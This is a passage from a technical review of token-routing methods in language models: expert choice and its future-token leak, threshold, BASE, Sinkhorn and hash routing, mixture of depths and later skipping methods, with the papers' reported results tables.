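Wang and colleagues also looked for the leak in a two-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When each expert chose from groups of 512 tokens, a quarter of a sequence, the loss showed an abnormal drop of about 10%. Shuffling tokens between sequences before forming the groups removed the drop. This is good evidence of a leak, since shuffling separates tokens from their neighbours without changing the group size. The drop did not appear with groups of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The formula gives the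 same capacity for any group size, so it does not predict how easily a model can use the leak.

Zhou and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy, putting tokens from the same sequence into separate groups. This would reduce the leak in training, but a model generating a single answer would still have no group of tokens to choose from.

Neither problem arises in a model that receives its whole input at once. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes image models that use expert choice, and a version of T5 that uses expert choice in the encoder, which processes the input, and token choice in the decoder, which generates the output. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to models that refine many positions of a text together.

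### Thresholds

An expert that picks the top 10% of a very large batch accepts roughly the tokens that score above some fixed value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, use such a value directly. Expert i processes a token if its logit zᵢ is above the expert's threshold τᵢ. After each training batch, the threshold moves slightly:

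τᵢ ← 0.999 τᵢ + 0.001 · (the mth-highest logit for expert i in the batch)

where m is the number of tokens the expert should receive. The threshold resembles an expert's price in quantile balancing, but a token here can use any number of experts. Since the decision depends only on the token's own logit and a stored number, it works the same way in training and in generation.

The load is equal only on average and varies from batch to batch. Sun and colleagues had to cap each expert's load so the GPUs would not run out of memory. For the first 4,000 steps they used ordinary expert choice, because the thresholds were still so inaccurate that most tokens fell below them.

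The comparison of routing rules used models with 575 million parameters, 16 routed experts per layer and an average of one routed expert per token, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The models trained with expert choice used thresholds during evaluation, so none of the validation losses benefit from a leak. CORE is a combined score on a set of benchmarks.

| Routing | Tokens each expert chose from | Validation loss | CORE |
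|---|---|---|---|
| No routed experts | | 3.002 | 15.7 |
| Token choice, no balancing | | 2.893 | 18.0 |
| Token choice, balancing loss | | 2.892 | 15.9 |
| Token choice, expert biases | | 2.898 | 18.0 |
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.910 | 17.9 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.845 | 18.8 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.843 | 19.9 |
| Thresholds | | 2.844 | 19.9 |

Thresholds gave a loss about 0.05 lower than token choice. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the difference was 0.067, and token choice would have needed 1.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss. Expert choice did as well as thresholds when the experts chose from at least 8,000 tokens. A model trained that way can therefore switch to thresholds for generation without retraining.

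Token choice did as well without balancing as with it, so uneven load evidently did little harm in this small model. The gain more likely comes from letting the number of experts vary, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' test. The CORE scores are less reliable than the losses, because two token-choice models with almost identical losses differ by two points on CORE, about as much as the gain from thresholds in the smaller model.

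It is also unclear whether the extra computation goes to the tokens that need it most. When experts chose from 2,000 tokens, harder tokens (those with a higher loss) used more experts. With thresholds, the number of experts per token varied less with loss, and it fell slightly for the hardest tokens.

### BASE layers

Expert choice leaves some tokens without an expert. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) instead gave every token exactly one expert and every expert the same number of tokens. A BASE layer looks for the assignment with the highest total score among those that meet both conditions. This is the optimisation problem behind quantile balancing, with k = 1.

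In the six-token example, the best assignment differs from expert choice in only one place. Expert 3 takes token 4, with a score of 0.20, instead of token 2, with 0.30. The total score falls from 3.45 to 3.35, but every token gets an expert.

Lewis and colleagues find the assignment with an auction, in which experts bid for tokens:

1. Each expert ranks the tokens by their score minus their current price, and selects as many as it should receive.
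2. For each selected token, it bids the amount by which that token's value exceeds the value of the best token it left out.
3. The highest bidder gets the token, and the token's price rises by the winning bid.
4. The auction repeats until every token has a bidder. After 100 rounds, a simpler greedy rule takes over.

The auction is too slow to run over the whole batch, so each GPU runs its own on a share of the tokens. Tokens from the same text tend to suit the same experts, so the system first shuffles tokens between GPUs. In the main experiments, each of 128 GPUs processed two sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each auction included only about eight tokens from any one sequence. Going by Wang and colleagues' shuffling test, this mixing probably also limited leakage during training.

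For generation, Lewis and colleagues sent each token to its highest-scoring expert instead of balancing the assignment, because a balanced assignment would depend on future tokens. The load was then less even than in models trained with a balancing loss, but still reasonably balanced.

After about 2.5 days of training on the same number of GPUs, the BASE model had lower perplexity than a Switch model and about the same as a top-2 model. It processed 545,000 tokens per second, compared with 469,000 for Switch and 292,000 for top-2. The BASE model had a single expert layer in the middle of the network, while the others had one in every second block, so the routing rule does not explain this difference in speed. When Lewis and colleagues gave the top-2 model a single large expert layer too, it did worse than BASE.

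### Sinkhorn routing

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) replaced the exact assignment with an approximation that runs faster on TPUs and GPUs. The approximation uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts with a table of positive scores and alternately rescales the columns to give every expert the same total and the rows to give every token the same total.

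Suppose token A has scores of 8 and 2 for two experts, and token B has 6 and 4. Both score higher for expert 1. Dividing each expert's scores by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.33 for A, and 0.43 and 0.67 for B. Dividing each token's new scores by their sum then gives 0.63 and 0.37 for A, and 0.39 and 0.61 for B. A still scores higher for expert 1, but B now scores higher for expert 2. Further rounds bring the experts' totals closer to equality. The final scores are fractions, so choosing one expert per token from them gives a nearly equal load, whereas the auction guarantees an exactly equal one.

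### Hash routing

Lewis and colleagues noticed that the experts in their model often responded to very simple features. One specialised in possessives such as "his" and "their", and another in numbers. The current token alone was often enough to predict which expert would process it.

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed table, built before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. Every occurrence of "dog" goes to the same expert, whatever the context. To spread the load, they assigned tokens in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, and gave each one to the expert with the least load so far. The balance is not perfect, because a very common token can exceed an expert's fair share by itself.

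The table compares perplexities for models that do the same amount of computation per token.

| Training text and expert layers | No experts | Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 experts | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 experts | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 experts | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Mixed English text, one layer of 64 experts | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
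| Wikipedia, one layer of 16 experts, 8,000-token vocabulary | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, one layer of 16 experts, 268,000-token vocabulary | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

The fixed table beat the trained router in four of the six comparisons. In a separate test using models with 4.5 billion parameters, it also beat BASE throughout training and completed about 11% more updates per second. Roller and colleagues concluded that perhaps no existing method routed tokens particularly well.

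Other experiments in the same paper suggest why hashing did better than the learned router. Assigning similar tokens to the same expert gave a perplexity of 23.90, worse than assigning tokens at random (23.22). Learned routers tend to group similar tokens, which may put them at a disadvantage. Training a Switch router on the token's identity instead of its vector in the network lowered perplexity from 23.65 to 23.43, almost halfway to the hash result. A fixed table also lets each expert train on the same kinds of token from the first step, whereas a learned router keeps changing which tokens an expert receives.

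Roller and colleagues also chose the expert according to the next token, which the model had to predict. Perplexity fell to 1.97. With 64 experts, the choice of expert reveals at most six bits about that token, and this was almost enough to solve the task. The result is better evidence of how damaging a leak is than of how powerful routing can be, although they took it as a sign of the latter. When they used a model's prediction of the next token instead, perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than with no experts.

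Learned routing did better than hash routing in later comparisons. Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with up to 200 billion parameters and between 2 and 512 experts per layer. Sinkhorn routing did best at every model size, a router trained by reinforcement learning came second, and hash routing came last. In Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, hash routing averaged 81.3%, below both GShard and expert choice.

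The number of expert layers may explain part of the disagreement. Roller and colleagues found that hash routing did best against Switch in models with a single expert layer and fell slightly behind in models with five. Clark and colleagues put experts in every second block. All three kinds of routing still beat models without experts, and hash routing provides a large part of the benefit without learning anything. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having more parameters and using them consistently, though a good router adds to it.

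### Hash routing in DeepSeek-V4

Li observes that neither BASE nor expert choice replaced top-k token choice in models that generate text, because assigning a whole batch jointly does not suit generating text one token at a time. Hash routing avoids this problem and has returned in a limited role. DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks in its first few blocks. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, has experts in every block and uses hash routing in the first three. The remaining blocks, 58 of 61 in the Pro model, have learned routers with expert biases.

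According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* documentation, these layers use a fixed table to select the experts for each token in the vocabulary, but trained parameters determine those experts' gate weights. Each token uses six experts, compared with one in Roller and colleagues' main experiments.

DeepSeek-AI describes the change in two sentences and gives no reason there. Load balance is a plausible motive, because a fixed table cannot collapse during training and the first expert layers are often the hardest to balance, especially with the Muon optimiser, which DeepSeek-AI used for most of V4's parameters. Better predictions seem a less likely motive, since Roller and colleagues found that a hash layer helped least when it came first in the network.

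However, a fixed table does not make the load equal. If it were equal, each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would receive 6/384, or about 1.6%, of tokens. If commas made up 4% of a text, each of the six experts assigned to them would receive at least 2.56 times the mean load. Developers can estimate this imbalance from word frequencies before training starts, and it does not grow as the experts learn.

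## Mixture of depths: routing tokens around whole blocks

Expert choice can also determine whether a token gets any computation at all. In mixture of depths, Raposo and colleagues treat a whole transformer block as a single expert that selects a fixed number of tokens from each sequence, while the other tokens skip the block through the residual connection. The saved computation can make the model faster or allow a larger model with the same total compute.

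### How a token enters or skips a block

The router multiplies each token's vector xᵢ by a single trained vector w, which gives one router score per token, rᵢ = w · xᵢ. The block then selects the C tokens with the highest scores in the sequence, where C is its capacity, which the designer sets before training. The outgoing vector is

xᵢ + rᵢ · fᵢ(X̃) if rᵢ is among the C highest scores

xᵢ otherwise

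where X̃ is the set of selected tokens, and f is the attention and feed-forward computation. The result for one token depends on the whole set because attention moves information between tokens.

Suppose a block has a capacity of 2 and the six words "The capital of France is Paris" score 0.3, 1.8, −0.6, 2.4, 0.9 and −1.1. Only "capital" and "France" enter the block, and the vector for "France" becomes x + 2.4 · f. The next routed block has its own router and may select other words, so a token can skip several blocks and still enter a later one. With early exit, an older way to save computation, a token that exits skips all the remaining layers.

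Multiplying the block's output by rᵢ, like multiplying an expert's output by its gate weight, lets the router learn from the language-modelling loss, which it could not do from the selection alone. For each selected token, training moves w towards the token's vector if slightly more of the block's output would lower the loss, and away from it if slightly more would raise the loss. A skipped token contributes nothing to this update, so the router gets no direct evidence of how the block would have affected that token. Raposo and colleagues also tried including the router score on the path of skipped tokens, but found this unnecessary.

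Mixture-of-Depths considered letting each token choose between the block and the residual path, but that would have needed a balancing loss to stop all the tokens from choosing the same path. Ranking the tokens needs no such loss, and it lets the router secure places for the most important tokens by giving them high scores. Because there is only one block to enter, ranking cannot send a token to several experts, as expert choice sometimes does.

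The fixed capacity also keeps tensor sizes constant, as in the Switch Transformer, and makes the total computation the same for every training sequence.

### The saving at 2,048 tokens

Raposo and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and in their best models every other block had a capacity of 256 tokens. The table shows the compute used by a routed block and the average over one routed and one ordinary block.

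| Computation | Ordinary block | Routed block | Routed share | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs for attention scores | 2,048² = 4,194,304 | 256² = 65,536 | 1/64 | 51% |
| Tokens in the feed-forward network | 2,048 | 256 | 1/8 | 56% |

In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This roughly halves both pair counts, so their ratio stays almost the same. The computation for the matrix multiplications that prepare tokens for attention also falls to an eighth.

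The total saving depends on the model's width. For vectors of 1,024 numbers and a feed-forward inner layer four times as wide, an ordinary block uses about 25 million FLOPs per token for matrix multiplications, plus about 8 million for comparing tokens and combining their information. A routed block uses a little under 10% of that total, so the average over both kinds of block is about 55% of an ordinary block's FLOPs. *DTRNet* (2025) reports a matching ratio of 0.55 for a 360-million-parameter version of the same design.

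Reducing the capacity further would save little, because half the blocks still process every token and the average would be 50% even with a capacity of zero. The main use of the saving is to add blocks. If blocks use 55% of the usual computation on average, a model can have about 1.8 times as many of them for the same computation per token.

During generation, a model stores information about earlier tokens for use in attention, and a routed block needs to store it only for the tokens that enter it. Raposo and colleagues expected this to save significant memory but did not study it closely. They noticed that some of their larger models needed fewer TPUs than ordinary models of the same size.

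### A skipped token is invisible to the others

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value the token takes in. If a token skips a block, the model computes none of these for it in that block, so later tokens cannot attend to it there.

In the six-word example, "France" can take in information from "capital", but not from "The" or "of". A token's score therefore has to reflect both how much the block may improve the prediction made at that token and how useful the token's information may be to later tokens. A name might be easy to process when it first appears but important for answering a question several sentences later. The router learns to weigh these two factors only through their combined effect on the loss. The ordinary blocks between routed ones limit the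 harm from skipping a token, since every token can attend to all earlier ones there.

Raposo and colleagues suggest routing queries separately from keys and values, so other tokens could attend to a token that isn't itself updated. SkipLayer, a Google method introduced in *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2023), already did this. It computed keys and values for every token, including those that skipped the rest of the layer. When the researchers left out the skipped tokens' keys and values, predictions got worse.

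Keeping the skipped tokens' keys and values reduces the saving. With 256 queries and 2,048 keys, attention compares 524,288 pairs, which is an eighth of the full number instead of 1/64, and every token needs the matrix multiplications for its key and value. *X-MoD* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off in a much deeper successor to mixture of depths. At equal training compute, the loss was 2.427 without the skipped tokens' keys and values and 2.564 with them. But the version that kept them used more compute per token, so it trained on only 47% as many tokens. The result favours leaving them out when training compute is fixed, but doesn't show that the missing context is useless.

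### Results at equal training compute

A fair comparison has to account for model size as well as computation. With a fixed training budget, a larger model processes fewer tokens, while a smaller one processes more but can learn less from them, so the best size lies in between. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers and mixture-of-depths models of many sizes on the same budgets and compared the best of each kind.

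"Mixture of Depths" first used a small budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to find good settings, trying capacities from 12.5% to 95% of the sequence, in every block or every other block. Routing only every other block was crucial. With this setup, results improved gradually as the capacity fell to 12.5%, and worsened below it. Skipping seven tokens out of eight in a block can help because it frees computation for a larger model or more training text.

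The researchers then used the best setting to train models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters with training budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. At every budget, the best mixture-of-depths model had more parameters and a lower loss than the best ordinary model, while using about as many FLOPs per forward pass (one run of the model over a sequence). A designer can therefore find the right size by enlarging the model until its forward pass uses as many FLOPs as that of the best ordinary transformer. Adding blocks worked better than making them wider.

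The largest reported gain over an ordinary model was 1.5% in the training objective, with the same training compute and about the same training time. If the ordinary model's loss were 2.7, this would lower the loss by 0.04 and perplexity by about 4%.

A designer can instead make the model faster while keeping the loss the same. A mixture-of-depths model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and its training steps were more than 60% faster. Both models used the same total compute and trained for about the same time, so the faster one took more steps and processed correspondingly more text. The benefit comes after training, when each forward pass takes less compute. The 1.5% and 60% figures come from different models, so a designer cannot expect both at once, although some models had a smaller improvement in both loss and speed.

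As a control, Raposo and colleagues replaced the router's scores with random numbers from a normal distribution. This model did drastically worse than both the ordinary transformer and the model with a learned router, so skipping tokens at random in a larger model does not explain the gain.

This control is rather easy to beat, because random routing gives a block no consistent kind of token to learn from. Routing tokens by their identity with a fixed table, as in hash routing, would have been a harder test.

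The trained routers consistently sent some tokens through nearly every block and others around blocks whenever possible. In a preliminary analysis, the model's next-token predictions tended to be less certain for tokens that went through more blocks. This fits the idea that harder predictions get more computation, but Raposo and colleagues did not report how strong the relationship was.

### Deciding without later tokens

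As with expert choice, the training rule depends on later tokens, so a model cannot use it for generation. Raposo and colleagues tested two ways to make the routing decision from the current token alone.

One adds an auxiliary loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above zero and those of skipped tokens below it. Let qᵢ be 1 if token i is among the top C and 0 if it is not, and let pᵢ be the sigmoid of its score. The loss over n tokens is the binary cross-entropy

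−(1/n) Σ [qᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Its gradient with respect to each score is (pᵢ − qᵢ)/n. During generation, a token enters the block if pᵢ is above 0.5, or equivalently, if rᵢ is above zero. The table applies this to the six-word example, without the division by n.

| Word | Router score | Selected in training | Sigmoid | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | no | 0.57 | +0.57 |
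| capital | 1.8 | yes | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| of | −0.6 | no | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| France | 2.4 | yes | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| is | 0.9 | no | 0.71 | +0.71 |
| Paris | −1.1 | no | 0.25 | +0.25 |

With these scores, four words would enter during generation instead of two. Gradient descent lowers the scores of "The" and "is" the most because they are above zero even though neither word was selected. Unlike the language-modelling loss, the auxiliary loss gives skipped tokens a direct gradient, but it only reinforces the current selection, whether or not that selection was good.

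The auxiliary loss changes the router, so it can interfere with language modelling. Raposo and colleagues put the effect at about 0.2 to 0.3% of the main objective, which is noticeable when the largest gain is 1.5%. When Dong and colleagues retrained the original design, they gave the loss a weight of 0.0001, because a larger weight made language modelling worse and a smaller one left more disagreement between the router's decisions in training and in generation.

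The other method leaves the router alone and trains a small separate network to predict whether each token will be in the top C. This predictor receives the same vector as the router, but its gradient doesn't reach the rest of the model. It therefore doesn't affect the language-modelling objective, and it did not noticeably slow training.

Raposo and colleagues report that models quickly learn to make these decisions with 99% accuracy, although the caption to their generation results gives 97% early in training. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because always predicting a skip would be right 87.5% of the time. If the errors are split evenly between tokens that wrongly enter and tokens that wrongly skip, 4% of the tokens that should enter the block would skip it at 99% accuracy, and 12% would at 97%.

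They tested the models on 256,000 held-out sequences, about 500 million tokens, with a predictor making the routing decisions instead of the training rule. The loss was only slightly higher, and some models still beat the best ordinary transformer while using fewer FLOPs per forward pass. This test is more convincing than the training results, which may have benefited from leaked information. By Wang and colleagues' method, choosing one token in eight can leak up to 0.54 bits per token in each routed block. The small rise in loss suggests that these models made little use of it.

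*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim et al., 2025) compared the two methods in a related design that passes some tokens through the same blocks several times. With otherwise identical settings, the average benchmark score was 40.0% with the auxiliary loss and 39.4% with the separate predictor. The difference is small, but validation loss was also lower with the auxiliary loss.

With either method, the capacity is no longer fixed. Each token enters the block according to its own score, so the number that enter can vary from text to text, and the computation matches the planned budget only on average.

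### Combining depth routing with experts

Raposo and colleagues tried two ways of using mixture of depths and experts in the same model:

- **Staged:** a depth router first decides which tokens enter the block, and those tokens then go through attention and a layer of experts. The others skip both.
- **Integrated:** every token goes through attention, and the expert layer includes null experts, which do no computation. A single router chooses among the ordinary and null experts.

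The staged version saves more compute because tokens can also skip attention. The integrated version is simpler, since it needs only one router. "Mixture-of-Depths" reports that the gains from depth routing came on top of those from experts.

Raposo and colleagues also compared null experts with lowering the capacity of ordinary experts so that more tokens would be dropped. The null experts worked distinctly better. The researchers think this is because the router can learn to send a token along the residual path, whereas a dropped token has been routed to an expert that is already full.

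In *MoMa*, Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested the staged version with far more data. They trained models at Meta on over one trillion tokens of text and images, with separate experts for text and for images. In the models with depth routing, every other layer had a depth router that let in 25% of the tokens in a batch. The researchers enlarged these models to keep the FLOPs per token about the same as in the models without depth routing.

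With four text experts and four image experts, the largest model needed 3.7 times less compute than a dense model to reach the same training loss. Adding depth routing raised this factor to 4.2. Most of the improvement was on text, where the factor rose from 2.6 to 3.4, while on images it rose only from 5.2 to 5.3. Depth routing helped more when there was just one expert for each kind of token, so the benefits of depth routing and multiple experts seem to overlap.

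The saving in FLOPs also overstates the saving in time. In models matched to a 435-million-parameter dense model, depth routing reduced the tokens processed per second by about 16%. It added another router to each routed layer and made the mixture of text and image tokens less predictable, so some devices had more work than others.

Lin and colleagues found a more serious problem when they replaced the training rule with separate predictors. They trained each predictor after the main model had finished training, as a network with one hidden layer half as wide as the token vectors. Although depth routing had improved the training loss, the model with it then did worse than the one without it on every measure of perplexity they reported. On web pages containing text and images, for example, perplexity was 41.4 with depth routing and 39.0 without.

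Lin and colleagues used a smaller model to trace the problem to routing errors. Depth routing still helped when they kept the training router and selected the top tokens in each batch. They then added random noise to the selection, and the advantage disappeared once the noise exceeded 0.5%. They considered it impractical to train a predictor with so few errors. Raposo and colleagues' predictors had error rates of 1 to 3%, which would have been too high here.

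Their explanation is that a wrong skip is harder to repair than a wrong choice of expert. A token sent to an unsuitable expert still gets some computation, and with expert-choice routing another expert may also pick it. A token that wrongly skips a block gets no computation there, and other tokens in the block cannot attend to it.

Part of the advantage may also have come from leaked information. When Lin and colleagues kept the training router, its selection still depended on later tokens, so we can't tell from that test how much of the harm came from prediction errors and how much from losing any leaked information. But the sensitivity to noise is evidence that errors mattered, since changing so few decisions would leave most of any leaked information intact.

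The contrast with the earlier results is hard to explain because Lin and colleagues' models also used experts and images, had a higher capacity, and selected tokens across a batch rather than within each sequence. Their additional gain from depth routing was also modest, so a few errors could erase it. Until someone tests these differences separately, good results without experts are weak evidence that depth routing will help a model with experts during generation.

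### Scale, baselines and benchmarks

The original experiments were small by current standards. With the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per training token, an ordinary model with one billion parameters would reach the largest budget, 10²⁰ FLOPs, after about 17 billion tokens. By the same estimate, the 15-billion-parameter model in which Qiu and colleagues tested global balancing used about 60 times that budget. The gains appeared at all three budgets that Raposo and colleagues tested, but these span only a factor of 17, a narrow range from which to predict how a large commercial model would behave.

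The paper's comparison with ordinary transformers is a strength because Raposo and colleagues included smaller ordinary models at each budget. Their baseline therefore covers the simple alternative to skipping blocks, which is to train a model with fewer of them. Not every skipping method beats that alternative. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its method did no better at small scale than ordinary models with fewer layers. Raposo and colleagues also chose the capacity and spacing at the smallest budget and kept them for the larger ones, so the gains there are unlikely to have come from picking the best of many settings.

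The mixture of depths paper also doesn't compare its method with SkipLayer or early exit, so the results don't show how much of the gain is specific to that method. It doesn't focus on whether depth routing or experts would be better for a fixed budget. In Dong and colleagues' later comparison, at about 936 million parameters used per token, the model with experts reached a loss of 2.445, compared with 2.570 for mixture of depths. The model with experts had three times as many parameters in total, so it needed more memory.

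Raposo and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they did on downstream tasks such as question answering, where skipping a token could make the model miss a detail it needs later. SkipLayer's evaluation had covered 24 such tasks a few months earlier.

Dong and colleagues fill some of this gap by retraining the original setting. They used three model sizes and sequences of 32,768 tokens, and they evaluated with the threshold rule, so the scores did not benefit from later tokens. At equal training compute, mixture of depths raised the average over six benchmarks from 41.4% to 43.1% in the smallest model and from 48.1% to 49.3% in the largest. It also did better at all three sizes on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires information from much earlier in the text, so skipping did not visibly damage the use of context. But the reduction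 in loss shrank from 2.9% in the smallest model to 1.1% in the largest. The design was also not an exact copy, because by their description only the feed-forward output was multiplied by the router score.

These gains depend on spending the saved computation on more blocks or more training text. In the *DTRNet* comparison, which kept model size and training data the same, letting 12.5% of tokens into a block gave lower scores on most benchmarks than letting in 70%. On LAMBADA, accuracy was 29.0% at the lower setting and 31.5% at the higher one.

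## Later methods for skipping computation

Figliolia and Millidge (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that open production models have not widely adopted mixture of depths, mainly because skipping usually makes a model less capable than the same model without skipping. No large released model appears to use the original form. Later researchers have still tried to vary the computation per token, but many have dropped the fixed capacity or let tokens skip single experts instead of whole blocks.

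*Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each token attend to its own keys and values from earlier layers. Despite the similar name, the method differs from Mixture of Depths. It skips no computation and adds 3.7% to the FLOPs.

### Converting a trained model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have added skipping to finished models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *MoDification*, replaced top-k selection with a threshold. A token enters a block if its router score, which lies between 0 and 1, is at least p, a threshold of 0.5 or 0.55. This rule also works in generation, and the number of tokens that enter can differ from block to block. To encourage skipping, training adds the loss

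α Σⱼ Fⱼ Gⱼ

where Fⱼ is the share of tokens that enter block j and Gⱼ is the block's average score. This resembles the Switch balancing loss, but it pushes tokens out of every block, while the language-modelling loss pulls them back into the blocks that help.

Zhang and colleagues converted models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using about 10 billion training tokens for each. They also converted the same models with the original top-k method.

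| Model | Version | Latency (seconds) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Unmodified | 14.5 | 45.0 | 12.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mixture of depths | 21.6 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MoDification | 13.5 | 36.4 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Unmodified | 201 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mixture of depths | 276 | 41.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | MoDification | 178 | 54.6 | 38.0 |

After conversion with the original method, the smaller model did no better than guessing on MMLU, whose questions have four options, and it also became slower. Zhang and colleagues attribute both problems to top-k, because the operation itself takes time and a fixed capacity makes important blocks skip as many tokens as unimportant ones. The result shows that the gains don't transfer easily to existing models, but it is not a failed replication of Raposo and colleagues' results, since they trained from scratch.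 With MoDification, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 14 points on MMLU and became only 11% faster.

### Training only the router

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Router-Tuning*, leave the model's own weights unchanged and train only the routers, which make up less than 0.01% of the parameters. A token skips a layer if its sigmoid score is below 0.5. The router's weights start at zero, which gives every token a score of exactly 0.5, so at first every token enters. A penalty then lowers the share of tokens that enter:

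λ · max(0, share that enters − target share)

He et al. added routers with a capacity of 50% to 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and compared the effects of letting tokens skip different parts of the model. Training takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

| What tokens can skip | Relative speed | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 69.7% |
| Whole blocks | 1.24 | 61.4% |
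| Feed-forward networks | 1.05 | 62.0% |
| Attention | 1.18 | 68.7% |
| Attention, with one decision for the whole text | 1.21 | 69.4% |

Skipping attention reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas skipping feed-forward networks reduced it nearly as much as skipping whole blocks and saved little time. The 21% speed-up that He and colleagues emphasise comes from a single decision for the whole text, so it does not measure token routing. Deciding separately for each token was slower because the texts in a batch then had different numbers of tokens and needed padding.

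*Dr.LLM* also adds routers to trained models, but its routers can repeat a block as well as skip it. A search first finds good combinations of blocks, and the routers learn from these examples.

### Scores taken from attention

A-MoD, which Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, propose, has no router parameters at all. It scores each token by how much attention it received in the previous layer:

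rᵢ = (1/HN) Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼᵢ

Here aₕⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives to token i in attention head h, and the average covers all H heads and N tokens. For example, if there is one head and three tokens have attention weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the scores are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. With a capacity of one, only the first token enters the layer. The layer doesn't multiply its output by the score, which keeps a converted model closer to the original.

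Gadhikar and colleagues tested A-MoD on image classification, where each token is a patch of the picture. They compared it with a learned router and with ordinary models that had fewer layers and used about the same number of FLOPs. With a capacity of 50%, the smallest model reached 71.8% accuracy with A-MoD, 69.8% with a learned router and 71.1% with fewer layers. For the largest model, the figures were 82.8%, 82.0% and 80.3%. The learned router did worse than removing layers in the two smallest models.

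The method does not carry over directly to text generation, because a token's score depends partly on how much later tokens attend to it.

### Skipping small updates

In an ordinary transformer, a low router score does not guarantee that a block would change the token's vector only slightly, because the block can compensate with a longer output. Figliolia and Millidge remove this possibility by fixing the length of the output and making it perpendicular to the token's vector. Adding it then turns the vector by an angle that the model can calculate before running the layer:

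angle = arctan(α m)

The layer learns α, and a small gate computes m, a number between 0 and 1, from the token's vector. A token skips the layer if the angle is below a chosen fraction of the maximum, arctan(α). For example, if α = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the angle is 3.4 degrees, which is 30% of the 11.3-degree maximum. A skipped layer still adds a fixed trained direction, which takes almost no computation.

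Figliolia and Millidge tested this in a model with experts that had 900 million parameters, about 150 million of them active per token. With 40% skipping, the training loss was 0.039 above that of their full model. An ordinary network with a learned router was 0.106 above the same full model, but its loss was already 0.019 higher without skipping. Skipping therefore added about 0.088, more than twice as much as with the new rule. The learned router could also skip any layer, whereas Raposo and colleagues had found it crucial to route only every other block.

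In a second experiment, Figliolia and Millidge kept the total parameter count and the training compute fixed, and used the saved computation to train on more text.

| Skipping rate | Training tokens | Training loss | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 billion | 2.388 | 156 million |
| 5% | 52.3 billion | 2.386 | 150 million |
| 20% | 60.9 billion | 2.388 | 131 million |
| 40% | 77.9 billion | 2.406 | 106 million |

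Skipping 20% reduced the compute needed to run the model but did not change its quality. The original experiments reported lower losses at equal compute, but they could also use the saved compute for a larger model.

### Null experts

Raposo and colleagues had already tried null experts, which let a token skip computation in an expert layer. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds three kinds of null expert to the ordinary ones. One outputs zero, another returns the token's vector unchanged, and the third mixes that vector with a trained one, which takes very little computation. If each token uses two experts, a token routed to one ordinary expert and one null expert needs half the usual expert computation. Every GPU can hold all the null experts, so routing a token to one causes no network traffic. The expert layers processed tokens 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast as those in ordinary mixture-of-experts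 models of the same size, and accuracy was better.

The Chinese company Meituan used null experts at a much larger scale in LongCat-Flash, an open model with 560 billion parameters. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 null experts that return their input. The router selects 12 of these 768 experts for each token, with a target average of eight ordinary experts per token.

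Adjusting the biases of the ordinary experts balances their load and controls total computation by keeping the average near this target. Each ordinary expert should receive 8/512 (1/64) of the tokens, and its bias changes in proportion to its distance from that share. The biases of the null experts stay fixed. If tokens start to use nine ordinary experts on average, those experts receive an eighth more than their target, so their biases fall and tokens become more likely to be routed to null experts.

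LongCat-Flash uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, with an average of about 27 billion. The average stayed within 1% of the target.

Null experts may have reached a large released model because the routing works unchanged in generation and every token still goes through attention.

### Repeating the same layers

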